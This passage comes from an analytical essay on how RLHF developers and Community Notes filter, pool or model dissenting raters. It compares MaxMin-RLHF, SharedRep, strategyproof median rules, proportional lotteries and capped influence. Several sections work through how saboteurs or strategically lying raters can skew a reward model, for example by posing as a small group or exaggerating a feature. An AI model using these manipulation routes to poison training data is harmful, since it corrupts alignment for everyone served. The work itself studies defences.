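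Suppose μ is 0.5, and majority and minority raters have viewpoints of +1 and −1. If the majority rates a note helpful and the minority rates it unhelpful, f_n = 0.5 accounts for every rating and i_n stays at 0. If both groups rate the note helpful, the ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so i_n has to rise to 0.5. Twitter published notes with an i_n of at least 0.40, so it would have published the second note but not the first, even if 80% of raters had found the first helpful. This example leaves out the penalties that keep the fitted values small. Twitter penalised i_n five times as heavily as the viewpoints, so that the model would attribute ratings to viewpoint wherever possible.

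The system also filters raters. It scores all notes once, labels the clear cases "helpful" or "not helpful", and checks how often each rater matched those labels. It then leaves out raters who matched less than 66% of the time and scores the notes again. The match rate counts only ratings made before the rater could have known the label, to stop people from copying the result.

Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a later description of the rules, gives the formula as

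(s − 10h) / t,

where t is the number of ratings that count, s is how many of them matched, and h is the number of notes the rater called helpful that other raters overwhelmingly considered abusive. Someone who matched 16 labels out of 20 scores 0.80 and passes. If that person had also endorsed one abusive note, the score would be 0.30. The stated purpose is to favor people who can tell which notes will help readers with different viewpoints, and to make manipulation harder.

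This filter is less likely to remove some dissenters than the 66% cutoff suggests. Notes that divide raters by viewpoint usually get no label, so they don't count toward anyone's match rate. If all the contested items in the example go unlabeled, minority and majority raters both match 80% of the remaining labels. If the contested items were labeled according to the majority view, minority raters would match only 62% on average, which is below the cutoff.

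This protection covers only disagreements that the scale captures. Wojcik and colleagues used a single dimension of viewpoint because their data were sparse and a second dimension barely improved the predictions. If a minority disagreed with the majority in a way unrelated to that dimension, its disagreement would look like ordinary error. If each rater had ten ratings that counted, three of them on items where the minority disagreed in this way, 42% of minority raters would reach the cutoff, compared with 88% of majority raters.

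In Twitter's early data, the filters removed about half of the raters and about half of the ratings. They removed raters for disagreement, but also for not having rated at least one clearly labeled note early enough. Separate rules excluded people who had written poor notes.

The published notes appealed to both political sides. In a survey experiment, Republicans rated notes chosen by matrix factorisation about 10 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats about 3 points more helpful. The experiment tested complete algorithms, so it doesn't show whether removing raters helped. Requiring broad agreement also lets each side block the other's notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that this is why the system does too little about divisive posts.

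In May 2025, X added a check for coordinated raters to Community Notes (BetaNews, *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system*, 2025). According to X's statement in Social Media Today, ratings with anomalous correlations no longer help a note become "helpful". Sincere people who share a minority preference also produce correlated ratings, so the check's effect on them depends on how much correlation X treats as anomalous.

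### Who publishes the removed ratings

The timing of the screening largely determines whether anyone can study the removed dissent later.

| System | When screening happens | Published removals | Can others recover the dissent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Before hiring | None | No, because rejected candidates supplied no training data |
| HelpSteer2 | During collection, by item and by rater | About half of all ratings | Partly |
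| Chatbot Arena | While users vote | Test results for 50 users | Only if released votes include flagged users |
| Community Notes | Between two rounds of scoring | About half of raters in early data | Yes |

OpenAI's account of its hiring test doesn't give the number of candidates, the pass rate or any of the rejected candidates' answers. Wang and colleagues report how much data the two companies dropped, but not how many raters Scale AI removed or what those raters preferred. Some of the dropped data survived, since Zhang and colleagues restored HelpSteer2's high-disagreement pairs. *Chatbot Arena* doesn't describe the tastes of the ordinary user its test flagged.

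Many developers publish even less. Wang and colleagues point out that Meta disclosed little beyond the amount of data it used, which was over a million comparisons for Llama 2 and about 10 million samples of several kinds for Llama 3.

Community Notes is the exception because X publishes both its algorithm and its data, so anyone can audit them. The filter leaves raters out of the second scoring without deleting their ratings, so a researcher could lower the 66% cutoff and see which notes change. Meta's program of the same name also requires agreement between people who have disagreed in the past. But outside researchers told the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, that neither Meta nor TikTok has published its algorithm or its raters' data.

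Even complete removal records would not include raters who hide their preferences to keep the job. Liu and colleagues study contracts that pay a bonus for passing a quality check, or that pay in proportion to measured quality. If quality is measured by agreement with an expert from the majority, an honest minority rater in the example scores 57%. The same rater could score 68% and earn more by choosing what the majority seems to want, and the data would then never show that the rater disagreed.

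## What models learn when dissenting raters are removed, pooled or modelled separately

Screening rules show which raters are likely to be removed, but not how removing them affects what the model learns. Several research teams have come closer to finding this out by training models on the same feedback but handling disagreement differently.

### Keeping every rating or taking a majority vote

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each answer, and they gave it different ratings in 85% of cases.

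The team then trained seven language models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored their answers for toxicity. The number of labels in the table follows from the number of answers and the rate of disagreement.

| Ratings used for training | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
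| Majority vote for each answer | Up to 1,761 | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives and weakens alignment.

The results don't fully support this explanation. Using only the first rater's rating keeps dissenters in proportion to their numbers, but it did slightly worse than majority voting. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves no record of who disagreed. The models may have benefited mainly from having more ratings, or more finely graded ones. Dissent may still have contributed, since a single dissenter can shift an average but not a majority vote. Training on unanimous ratings did worst, but it also used about a twentieth as many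 labels, and the team didn't compare it with an equally small random sample.

The toxicity score is also a general safety measure, so it doesn't measure whether any minority got answers it preferred. Men in the study rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. If a minority of raters find blunt answers acceptable, a model that avoids them will get a better toxicity score but serve those raters worse.

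The extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that the team had already removed about 25% of the people it recruited, or roughly 365, so even the condition that kept every rating excluded them. Those removed had failed attention checks, finished in under five minutes, or given the same rating for all five qualities. The experiment therefore compares ways of combining ratings after screening and doesn't test the screening itself.

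In another experiment, Ali and colleagues trained separate models on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings, so neither was a minority in the training data. The study had 138 Black raters, who could supply at most 690 ratings of each quality.

Models trained on women's feedback scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, where one point is 0.01 on the scale. Emotional awareness scores were 4.9 points higher for models trained on liberals' feedback than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher for models trained on White raters' feedback than on Black raters'.

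These differences are small but consistent across the seven models, so removing one group's raters could change what a model learns. They don't show which group's ratings produced the better model. Black raters had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White raters had, which suggests that the two groups applied different standards, and the scores from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, could match one group's standard more closely than the other's. Ali and colleagues found 85% agreement between the judge and human experts, but they report no test in which Black and White raters compared the two models.

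### A lower bound for a single reward model

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, did measure results for each group. They also proved that a single reward model can't fit every group when groups have different preferences. Suppose a group supplies a share η of the comparisons, and ε measures how far its choice probabilities differ from those of the others. The distance between the pooled reward model's parameters and the ones that would suit this group is then at least

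ε(1 − η) / 4D,

where D is an upper limit on the size of the numbers that represent an answer inside the model.

On a contested pair in the example, majority raters choose the majority's answer 80% of the time and minority raters choose it 20% of the time, so ε is 0.6. The value of ε(1 − η) is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the minority and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the majority. These are also the distances from the pooled probability of 68% to the minority's 20% and the majority's 80%. The guaranteed mismatch is four times as large for the minority. Removing the minority raters would raise the minority's distance from 0.48 to 0.60 and reduce the majority's from 0.12 to zero.

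Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions doesn't help, because the bound already assumes unlimited data. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the mismatch carries over to the trained language model. The group's guaranteed loss is larger when its preferences are more unusual, when it supplies a smaller share of the data, and when training lets the model drift further from its starting point.

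### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, gives each group of raters its own reward model. When the groups are unknown, the method finds them with a version of expectation-maximisation. It assigns each rater to the reward model that makes their comparisons most probable, refits each model on its assigned raters' comparisons, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The developer chooses the number of groups in advance.

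The second stage trains one language model for everyone. At each step, the method calculates the average score each group's reward model gives to the current answers. It then adjusts the language model to raise the lowest average.

On a contested pair in the example, suppose each group's reward model scores that group's preferred answer 1.39 and the other answer zero. If the language model gives the majority's answer with probability q, the majority's average score is 1.39q and the minority's is 1.39(1 − q). Maximizing the lower of the two gives q = 0.5, so each answer appears half the time. The ordinary pooled fit with τ = 1 would give the minority's answer 32% of the time.

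A minority of five raters would also get its answer half the time if the method learned its preferences accurately. MaxMin treats groups equally whatever their size, while pooling counts each comparison equally. Choosing between them is a value judgment. MaxMin also gives raters a reason to appear worse off than they are.

Comparing the groups' scores also requires a common zero point, which the raters' comparisons don't provide. Raising all of one group's scores by the same amount would make the other group look worse off.

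Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model. They constructed an 80% majority that preferred positive reviews and a 20% minority that preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups. When the groups disagree about which of two answers is better, pleasing one group means giving the other an answer it likes less.

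The second test used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. The team built three datasets, each with two groups whose preferences came from written instructions. The accuracy figures below show how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices in one dataset. The win rates, averaged over the three datasets, show how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer over the original model's when judging by each group's preferences.

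| Training | Group ratio | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 55% | 53% |
| Single reward model | 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 56% | 48% |
| Single reward model | 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| Single reward model | 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin | 1:1 | – | – | 57% | 57% |

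In the rows with a 1:1 ratio, "smaller group" means the group that was smaller in the other rows. A single reward model predicted this group's preferences no better than chance when the ratio was 2:1, and worse than chance when it was 10:1. The win rates below 50% suggest that this group liked the trained model less than the original. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points, or 4 points after averaging. The steady fall in accuracy is better evidence than any single win rate.

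MaxMin's advantage is less clear. Its reward models appear to come from groups of equal size, since Chakraborty and colleagues describe dividing the 60 simulated training raters evenly. The fairest comparison is therefore with the single reward model at 1:1, where MaxMin leads by about 4 points for the second group. The experiment is good evidence that pooling hurts a small group, but it provides little evidence that MaxMin helps one. MaxMin also sorted every simulated rater into the right group by the fourth round, which would be harder with real raters who make mistakes.

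### Sharing features between groups

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that, under MaxMin, the minority's score fell as its share of the data shrank. The minority needed to make up about 20% of the data to score nearly as well as the majority.

Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, so its error shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. Out of 10,000 comparisons, a 20% minority supplies 2,000 and a 1% minority supplies 100, so the expected error is about 4.5 times as large for the 1% minority. MaxMin then trains the language model to satisfy a poor estimate of what the smaller group wants.

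SharedRep-RLHF reduces how much the model must learn from each group's comparisons alone. It uses everyone's comparisons to learn a small set of features that describe answers, then learns separate weights for how much each feature matters to each group. If the features were brevity and cheerfulness, for example, a small group's comparisons would only have to show how much the group values one relative to the other. The final stage still trains the model for the worst-off group, but it subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated scores.

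Mukherjee and colleagues state that the error for every group shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. This seems too strong, because a group that made only one comparison would reveal almost nothing about its weights, however many comparisons other people made. Sharing features should still help when groups care about the same qualities to different degrees. It would help less if only the minority cared about some quality, because the majority's comparisons would contain no information about it.

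The main experiments used constructed groups and gave the method the group label for each comparison. Software simulated the raters by scoring every answer on each group's preferences and always choosing the higher-scoring one, so the raters made no mistakes. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave positivity a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. In the other task, which used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The majority gave the remaining 80% to brevity, while the minority gave it to teaching through guiding questions.

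The table shows the minority's average score. Training on the true scores gave 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

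SharedRep did better than MaxMin for very small minorities on both tasks. On the mathematics task, MaxMin did better once the minority reached 15%, which suggests that a group with enough data can be better off with its own reward model.

The exact crossover point is uncertain, because the mathematics results don't follow a smooth pattern. MaxMin did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and SharedRep's score fell as the minority grew. A shortage of data can't explain either result, so differences between training runs may have contributed.

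The film-review task also suited SharedRep because both groups liked brevity. The extended version of *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes this as a shared preference that the method is designed to exploit. The main results give only the minority's scores, so they don't show what the majority lost. They also don't include a model trained on pooled comparisons or one trained with the minority removed.

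*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) proposes almost the opposite of trimming. It first trains a global reward model, then removes a country's comparisons that match the global model's rankings. It then trains a reward model for that country on the remaining comparisons, which a trimming method would treat as suspect.

In the example, if the global model always predicted the majority's answer, this filter would keep 38% of the minority raters' comparisons, made up of 24% in which they reported their own preference on contested pairs and 14% in which they made mistakes on shared pairs. More than a third of the remaining data would therefore be errors, and every remaining comparison on shared pairs would favor the answer that nobody prefers. The method's different weights for comparisons and its adjustable threshold might reduce this problem.

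### Filtering as the pool of raters grows

Filters also reduce the amount of training data, even when they remove only careless people. *Users as Annotators* (2025) ranked users by estimated attentiveness and trained DPO models on the comparisons that passed different cutoffs. The paper reports that a loose cutoff lets poor data in, while a strict one may leave too little data to train on, and that the best cutoff depended on how attentive the users were. The experiment measured a single win rate for each model, so it doesn't show whether filtering disadvantaged any group with different preferences.

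Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, studied a filter on comparisons from real people. About 100 online raters had compared pairs of clips of simulated robots moving. The team trained reward models on these comparisons and used those models to teach the robots to walk or run. They then repeated this with 10, 25, 50 and 100 raters, keeping the total number of comparisons the same.

The filter, RIME-offline, trains three reward models together. It ignores comparisons that conflict strongly with their predictions and temporarily reverses the most extreme ones. Robots trained with this filter performed worse as the number of raters grew, while those trained with PrefMoE, which combines four reward models, performed almost equally well with any number of raters. These results measure how well the robots moved, not how accurately the reward models predicted the raters' choices.

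The filter probably didn't cause the decline, because single reward models without a filter also got worse. PrefMMT, the single-model version of PrefMoE, got worse fastest. The table shows average scores on the walking and running tasks with 100 raters.

| Reward model | What it scores | Average robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single model | Each moment separately | 60.7 |
| RIME-offline filter | Each moment separately | 67.3 |
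| PrefMMT, single model | The whole clip | 77.4 |
| PrefMoE, four models | The whole clip | 84.3 |

Only models that score the same thing can be compared fairly. With 100 raters, the filter still improved on the ordinary single model by 6.6 points, and the mixture improved on PrefMMT by 6.9 points.

Yuan and colleagues attribute PrefMoE's stability to its four models learning different preferences. But PrefMoE combines the models based on the clip, not the rater, so for any two clips it predicts the same choice for everyone. If 80 raters prefer the first clip and 20 prefer the second, it can't assign rewards that match both groups' preferences. It can represent preferences that vary with the kind of movement, such as when raters care about balance in one and speed in another.

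PrefMoE also resists random errors. When the team reversed an additional 30% of the labels, it kept 88% of its original score, while PrefMMT kept 74%. A larger pool of raters may contain more people who label carelessly as well as more varied preferences, so either could explain why PrefMoE did better with 100 raters. The team reported no results for separate groups of raters.

### What removal does to each form of pluralism

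Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralistic alignment. Removing dissenters most directly harms the distributional form, which depends on knowing how opinion divides. If only the 80 majority raters remain in the example, they choose the more popular answer 80% of the time on both shared and contested pairs, so the data no longer show which pairs were contested.

With τ = 1, a model trained on these comparisons would give the less popular answer 20% of the time on every pair. On contested pairs this matches the minority's share of the raters only by coincidence, because the 20% would come from the majority's mistakes rather than the minority's preferences.

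Keeping all raters doesn't guarantee distributional pluralism either. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites evidence that training against a single reward model tends to make a language model's answers more alike. MaxMin errs in the other direction, giving a 20% minority's answer half the time.

A model trained without the dissenters might keep some Overton pluralism, because it could still list several views if a user asked for them. But the developer couldn't tell from the filtered comparisons which questions need more than one answer or how much support the missing view has, and would need surveys or new raters to find out.

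Steerable pluralism is the easiest form of pluralism to restore after filtering. Removing comparisons doesn't delete what the language model learned from its original training text, so it may still be able to write from the minority's viewpoint on request. If the developer stored the removed comparisons and recorded who made them, the developer could also train a reward model for the minority and use it to build a steerable version. Without those comparisons, the developer would have only the model's general representation of the group, which could be a stereotype.

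None of these teams tested whether steering can bring back a removed preference. Ali and colleagues came closest by training separate models for different groups, but they had each group's feedback from the start. In a useful test, researchers could remove one group's comparisons, train a model on the rest, try to steer it toward that group's preferences, and ask members of the group to judge the result.

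### The missing experiment

No experiment described here trained models on data known to contain both a sincere minority and saboteurs, then reported what happened to each. The tests of R3M and RE-PO added known errors to data with no identified minority, while the MaxMin and SharedRep experiments included minorities but no saboteurs. PrefMoE used data from real raters, but nobody established which dissenters were sincere.

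A suitable experiment would need real raters whose minority preferences stayed the same when a researcher repeated and reworded the questions, and people paid to sabotage the results. Some saboteurs could reverse every preference, while others could imitate the minority. The researchers would prepare four datasets, containing ratings from the majority alone, the majority with the minority, the majority with the saboteurs, and all three groups. They would then train models on each dataset, using pooling, filtering, reliability weights and separate group reward models in turn.

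The results would have to show how well each model served majority and minority raters, with separate figures for pairs on which the two groups agreed and pairs on which they disagreed. They would also have to show how often each model gave the answers the saboteurs wanted. An overall win rate or toxicity score could hide that a method stopped the saboteurs by ignoring the minority's preferences, or that it protected those preferences but also trained a separate reward model on the saboteurs' ratings.

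The test would need a fair amount of data from the minority. In the example, even a perfect reward model would predict only 80% of minority raters' choices, because the raters make mistakes. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% in one model to 75% in another would take about 1,100 comparisons per model, with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of finding a real drop of that size. Testing both models on the same comparisons would usually reduce that number.

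## Limiting a rater's influence without removing the rater

A developer can keep every rater but limit how much any rater or group influences the model. This doesn't require telling sincere dissenters from saboteurs. But the more influence the rule guarantees to small groups, the more an attacker gains by posing as one.

Suppose five saboteurs join the 100 raters in the example and promote an answer that no sincere rater wants. The table compares three rules on a contested pair. It assumes that the developer knows each rater's reported favourite and that training fully achieves each rule's intended result.

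| Rule | Minority's answer given, before the saboteurs join | Saboteurs' answer given, after they join |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the raters' scores | 0% | 0% |
| Shares in proportion to numbers | 20% | 5% |
| Equal treatment of groups (MaxMin-RLHF) | 50% | 33% |

Once MaxMin-RLHF counts the five saboteurs as a group, it gives them as much influence as the 80 majority raters. It would do the same for five sincere raters.

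### What raters gain by misreporting

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that MaxMin-RLHF isn't strategyproof, using an example with two raters. Each answer has two features, say brevity and warmth, and a rater's score is a weighted sum of them. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 brevity and no warmth. Rater 1 cares only about brevity, and rater 2 gives each feature a weight of one half.

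| | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2 | 0.50 | 0.375 |

If both raters are honest, the lower of their two scores is 0.50 for A and 0.375 for B, so MaxMin chooses A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth, the lower score for A drops to zero and MaxMin chooses B, which rater 1 prefers. A model that could mix the two answers would give B 57% of the time, so rater 1 would still benefit from lying.

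Raters can also manipulate a system that maximises the average score. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one rater can exaggerate the importance of a feature nobody cares about and steer the model to an answer that is almost worthless to everyone. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that raters become strategic once they understand the rule. The proofs show that raters have an incentive to lie, but not how many do. A paid rater probably knows little about how the developer fits the scores, while an organised campaign might study it closely.

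With k raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives raters no incentive to lie, can in the worst case deliver as little as 1/k of the average benefit that the best model would give. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer that is worthless to the other 99, and all of them like one compromise answer almost as much as their favourite. A rule that always follows one fixed rater is strategyproof, but it delivers about 1% of the compromise's average benefit. The proof of the 1/k result builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about how few voting rules are immune to lying. Real raters have more in common than the 100 in this example, so the usual loss should be smaller.

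### A median of individually fitted scores

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's comparisons most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Fit separate feature weights to each rater's comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each rater's weights that very probably contains the true ones.
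3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights, and repeat this for every combination of weights that the regions allow.
4. Judge each possible model by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the model that does best.

The last step is the pessimistic part. It stops the model from relying on preferences that the raters' comparisons barely support.

The next table shows what a median does with five raters' score gaps between answers A and B. A positive gap favours A.

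| Situation | Reported gaps | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five sincerely prefer A | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 | 1.40 | 1.4 |
| The first rater lies | −10, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 | −0.80 | 1.4 |
| Two sincerely prefer B | −1.2, −1.0, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| Two sincerely and strongly prefer B | −10, −10, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 | −3.04 | 1.4 |

The first rater's lie reverses the mean but can't lower the median, because that rater's honest gap was already below it. Reporting a gap above 1.4 would only push the median further from what that rater wants. Two sincere dissenters don't change the median, however strongly they feel, but a third would move it to their side.

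In the example of 100 raters, the median gap on contested pairs is 1.39, the same as if the developer had removed the 20 minority raters. Unlike removal, though, the median works feature by feature, so these raters keep their full influence on features where the groups agree. A reliability weight would reduce their influence on every feature.

The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in line with √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. The bound also depends on how well the rater's comparisons cover everything the model might do. The loss in average benefit is at most roughly

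√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The second part grows with the number of raters. If the developer doubles the pool, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons to keep this part from growing. If the constants left out of the formula equal 1, then with 100 raters and ten features, the second part falls below 1 only after 100,000 comparisons per rater. The formula gives an upper limit, so the method may do much better in practice.

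The first part relies on the median of many raters' weights approaching their average, which doesn't happen in every population. In the earlier example of the admissions chatbot, mentioning the Pell Grant gives students an average gain of 1.2 points but a median loss of 1 point, and recruiting more students like them changes neither number. The method also assumes that a model can adjust every feature independently, which is doubtful for text because a very short answer can't also be very thorough.

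### Influence in proportion to numbers

The simplest proportional rule, which economists call random dictatorship, picks a rater at random for each question and gives that person's favourite answer. Raters gain nothing by lying, because their report matters only when the rule picks them, and the truth then gets them the answer they want. The minority in the example would get its answer on 20% of contested pairs. If 20 saboteurs joined and copied the minority, its share would rise to 33% (40 of 120 raters).

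*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single model can give each person the same average benefit as this lottery. The proof assumes the developer already knows everyone's preferences. The lottery also never chooses compromises. If 100 raters each have a different favourite answer, it never picks the answer they all like almost as much as their favourite.

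Pooled comparisons don't reveal how many people favour each answer, because two populations with different favourites can produce identical totals. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work around this by calculating an upper limit for each group, where a group is everyone with the same favourite. People who like an answer best choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the answer's worst head-to-head result, u. The rule gives each answer with probability

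u / (sum of u over all answers).

In the earlier example where 55 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A, the worst results are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and zero for C. A therefore appears 55% of the time and B 45%. Under ordinary pooling, the 55 could win by pretending to prefer C to B. Here the same lie raises C's worst result to 0.45 and cuts A's probability to 38%.

Raters can still gain by lying in other cases. Suppose 40 raters rank the answers A, B, C, 30 rank them B, A, C, and 30 rank them C, B, A. If everyone is honest, A appears 31% of the time, but this rises to 40% if the first group moves B to the bottom of its ranking.

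Kim and colleagues define two guarantees for a group with share w:

- Population-proportional alignment means that the group's favourite appears with probability at least αw, where α = 1 would be perfect proportionality.
- Population-bounded manipulability means that, however the group misreports, its favourite appears with a probability below a limit that depends on w. For this rule, the limit is (w + 1)/2.

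The second guarantee is weak for small groups because it allows a 20% group up to 60% of the answers and a 1% group up to 50.5%. A tighter version, u/(u + 1 − w), helps when few outsiders like the group's favourite. On a pair where only the 20 minority raters want the minority's answer, u and w are both 0.2, so the limit is 20% and lying gains them nothing. But neither version stops an attacker from opening more accounts, which increases w.

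The first guarantee has limits too. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on pooled comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M in every case, where M is the number of answers. They also measured α on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Their proportional rule reached 0.49, so every film got at least about half its proportional share, while standard RLHF recommended a single film and scored zero. However, raters preferred the recommended film to a random one only 60% of the time under the proportional rule, compared with 78% under RLHF.

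A setting called β moves the rule towards the majority's choice. At β = 1, a group that lied raised its favourite's probability by 0.09 points on average, compared with 6.1 points under RLHF. Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model on preferences simulated by GPT-4.1. In a test of writing style, α rose from 0.38 with DPO to 0.50 with their method, but in a test of expertise it rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. They call the experiments initial evidence that the method can scale.

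The theory assumes that every rater has a fixed ranking and never slips. With the slips in the example, the minority's answer would appear on 32% of contested pairs instead of 20%, and an answer that nobody prefers would appear on 20% of shared pairs. An ordinary fit with τ = 1 gives the same results. Under stronger training, with τ = 0.1, the ordinary model gives the minority's answer only 0.05% of the time, while the proportional rule still gives it 32% of the time. The proportional rule therefore treats slips as preferences, which supports the view of Ghafouri and colleagues that developers should check whether choices are preferences before combining them.

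### A cap on each rater's effect

Another approach limits how much any one rater can change a score. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, call a rule L-Lipschitz resilient if leaving out any one rater changes each answer's score by at most L. F malicious raters working together can then shift a score by at most F × L.

The ordinary median fails this test. If one saboteur is the only person to rate an answer, that person's score is the median. If 100 raters split evenly between two positions, one more person can move the median from the middle all the way to their own side. Allouah and colleagues replace the median with the value z that minimises

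z²/(2L) + the sum of |z − x| over all raters,

where x is a rater's score. The first part pulls z towards zero, and each rater pulls it towards their own score with the same strength.

When applied to the score gaps in the example, the rule raises z by L for every rater above it and lowers it by L for every rater below it, stopping if z reaches either group's position. With L = 0.01, the contested gap is (80 − 20) × 0.01 = 0.60, and the shared gap is 1.00, so the minority makes the model less sure of the majority's answer. If 20 saboteurs copy the minority, the contested gap falls to 0.40, the largest change the cap allows. With L = 0.05, both gaps rise to 1.39 and the rule acts like an ordinary median, ignoring the 20 saboteurs. A small L therefore gives minorities and saboteurs steady but limited influence, but a large L can leave them with none.

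A small L also requires many raters. Five raters who agree can produce a gap of only 0.05 when L = 0.01, and many preference datasets have fewer than five raters per pair. A real reward model could combine evidence from many pairs, but the cap would then have to apply to each person's effect on the whole model, which is harder.

The team's full method, Mehestan, also deals with people who rate different answers on different scales. It stretches each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1, estimates a common scale from answers that several people have rated, and then applies the capped median. Allouah and colleagues prove that it recovers preferences that everyone shares if each answer has more than

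(8/L) × (largest difference between scores / smallest difference)²

raters. For four answers with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and L = 0.1, that is 1,280 raters per answer. Fewer may be enough, but the guarantee doesn't cover populations that disagree. The team even conjectures that no capped rule can always recover what a majority wants when each person rates only some answers. In simulations with 150 raters, a cap of 0.1 cost little accuracy without attackers and helped when there were some. Those attackers all submitted the same random scores, so they weren't imitating a minority.

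Capping each rater's influence doesn't limit the influence of whoever writes the answers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* shows that near-duplicate answers can distort a reward model fitted in the ordinary way. In the example with 55 and 45 raters, B has the highest average, but A would overtake it if the developer's model had produced ten near-copies of A. The paper proposes giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

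### Whose dissent ought to count

These rules give influence to different people, and we can't prove mathematically which rule is fair. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 23 voters ranking three options. Four voters rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count picks C. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, picks A. A third established method, ranked pairs, picks B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes alignment as a search for fair principles for including people's differing values.

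**Proportional representation** is based on the idea that people deserve an equal say, so a fifth of them should decide about a fifth of the result. Conitzer and colleagues would choose raters to represent everyone the system affects, much as some governments choose citizens' assemblies. They suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, and that a model could list several answers instead. A list would serve a minority user better than a model that picks answers at random and gives their preferred one a fifth of the time. The main objection is that weighting people equally ignores how much each has at stake and gives a cruel preference the same weight as any other.

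**Priority for those most affected** takes account of how much each rater has at stake. The 20 students who need the Pell Grant have more to lose than the 80 who find reading about it tedious. The InstructGPT team made a similar suggestion about text that particularly affects a minority group. But the developer has to find out who is affected, and if the rule relies on raters' own claims, they can gain influence by exaggerating, as in the example with brevity and warmth. Eligibility for a grant is easy to check, but offence or distress is much harder. Some of those affected, such as the small children and animals that Conitzer and colleagues mention, can't rate answers at all and would need representatives.

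**Majority rule with protected limits** lets the larger group decide unless someone does too badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive rules that maximise average benefit subject to limits on harm to individuals or groups. Suppose the developer in the example measures benefit relative to choosing answers by coin flip. A model that always follows the majority still gives the minority 40% of the benefit they would get from their ideal model, because the groups agree on most pairs. If the developer requires at least 60% for every group, the model has to give the minority's answer on a third of contested pairs, and the majority's benefit falls from 100% to 80%. Someone still has to set the limit and decide which groups it protects, and five saboteurs who passed as a protected group would also benefit from it.

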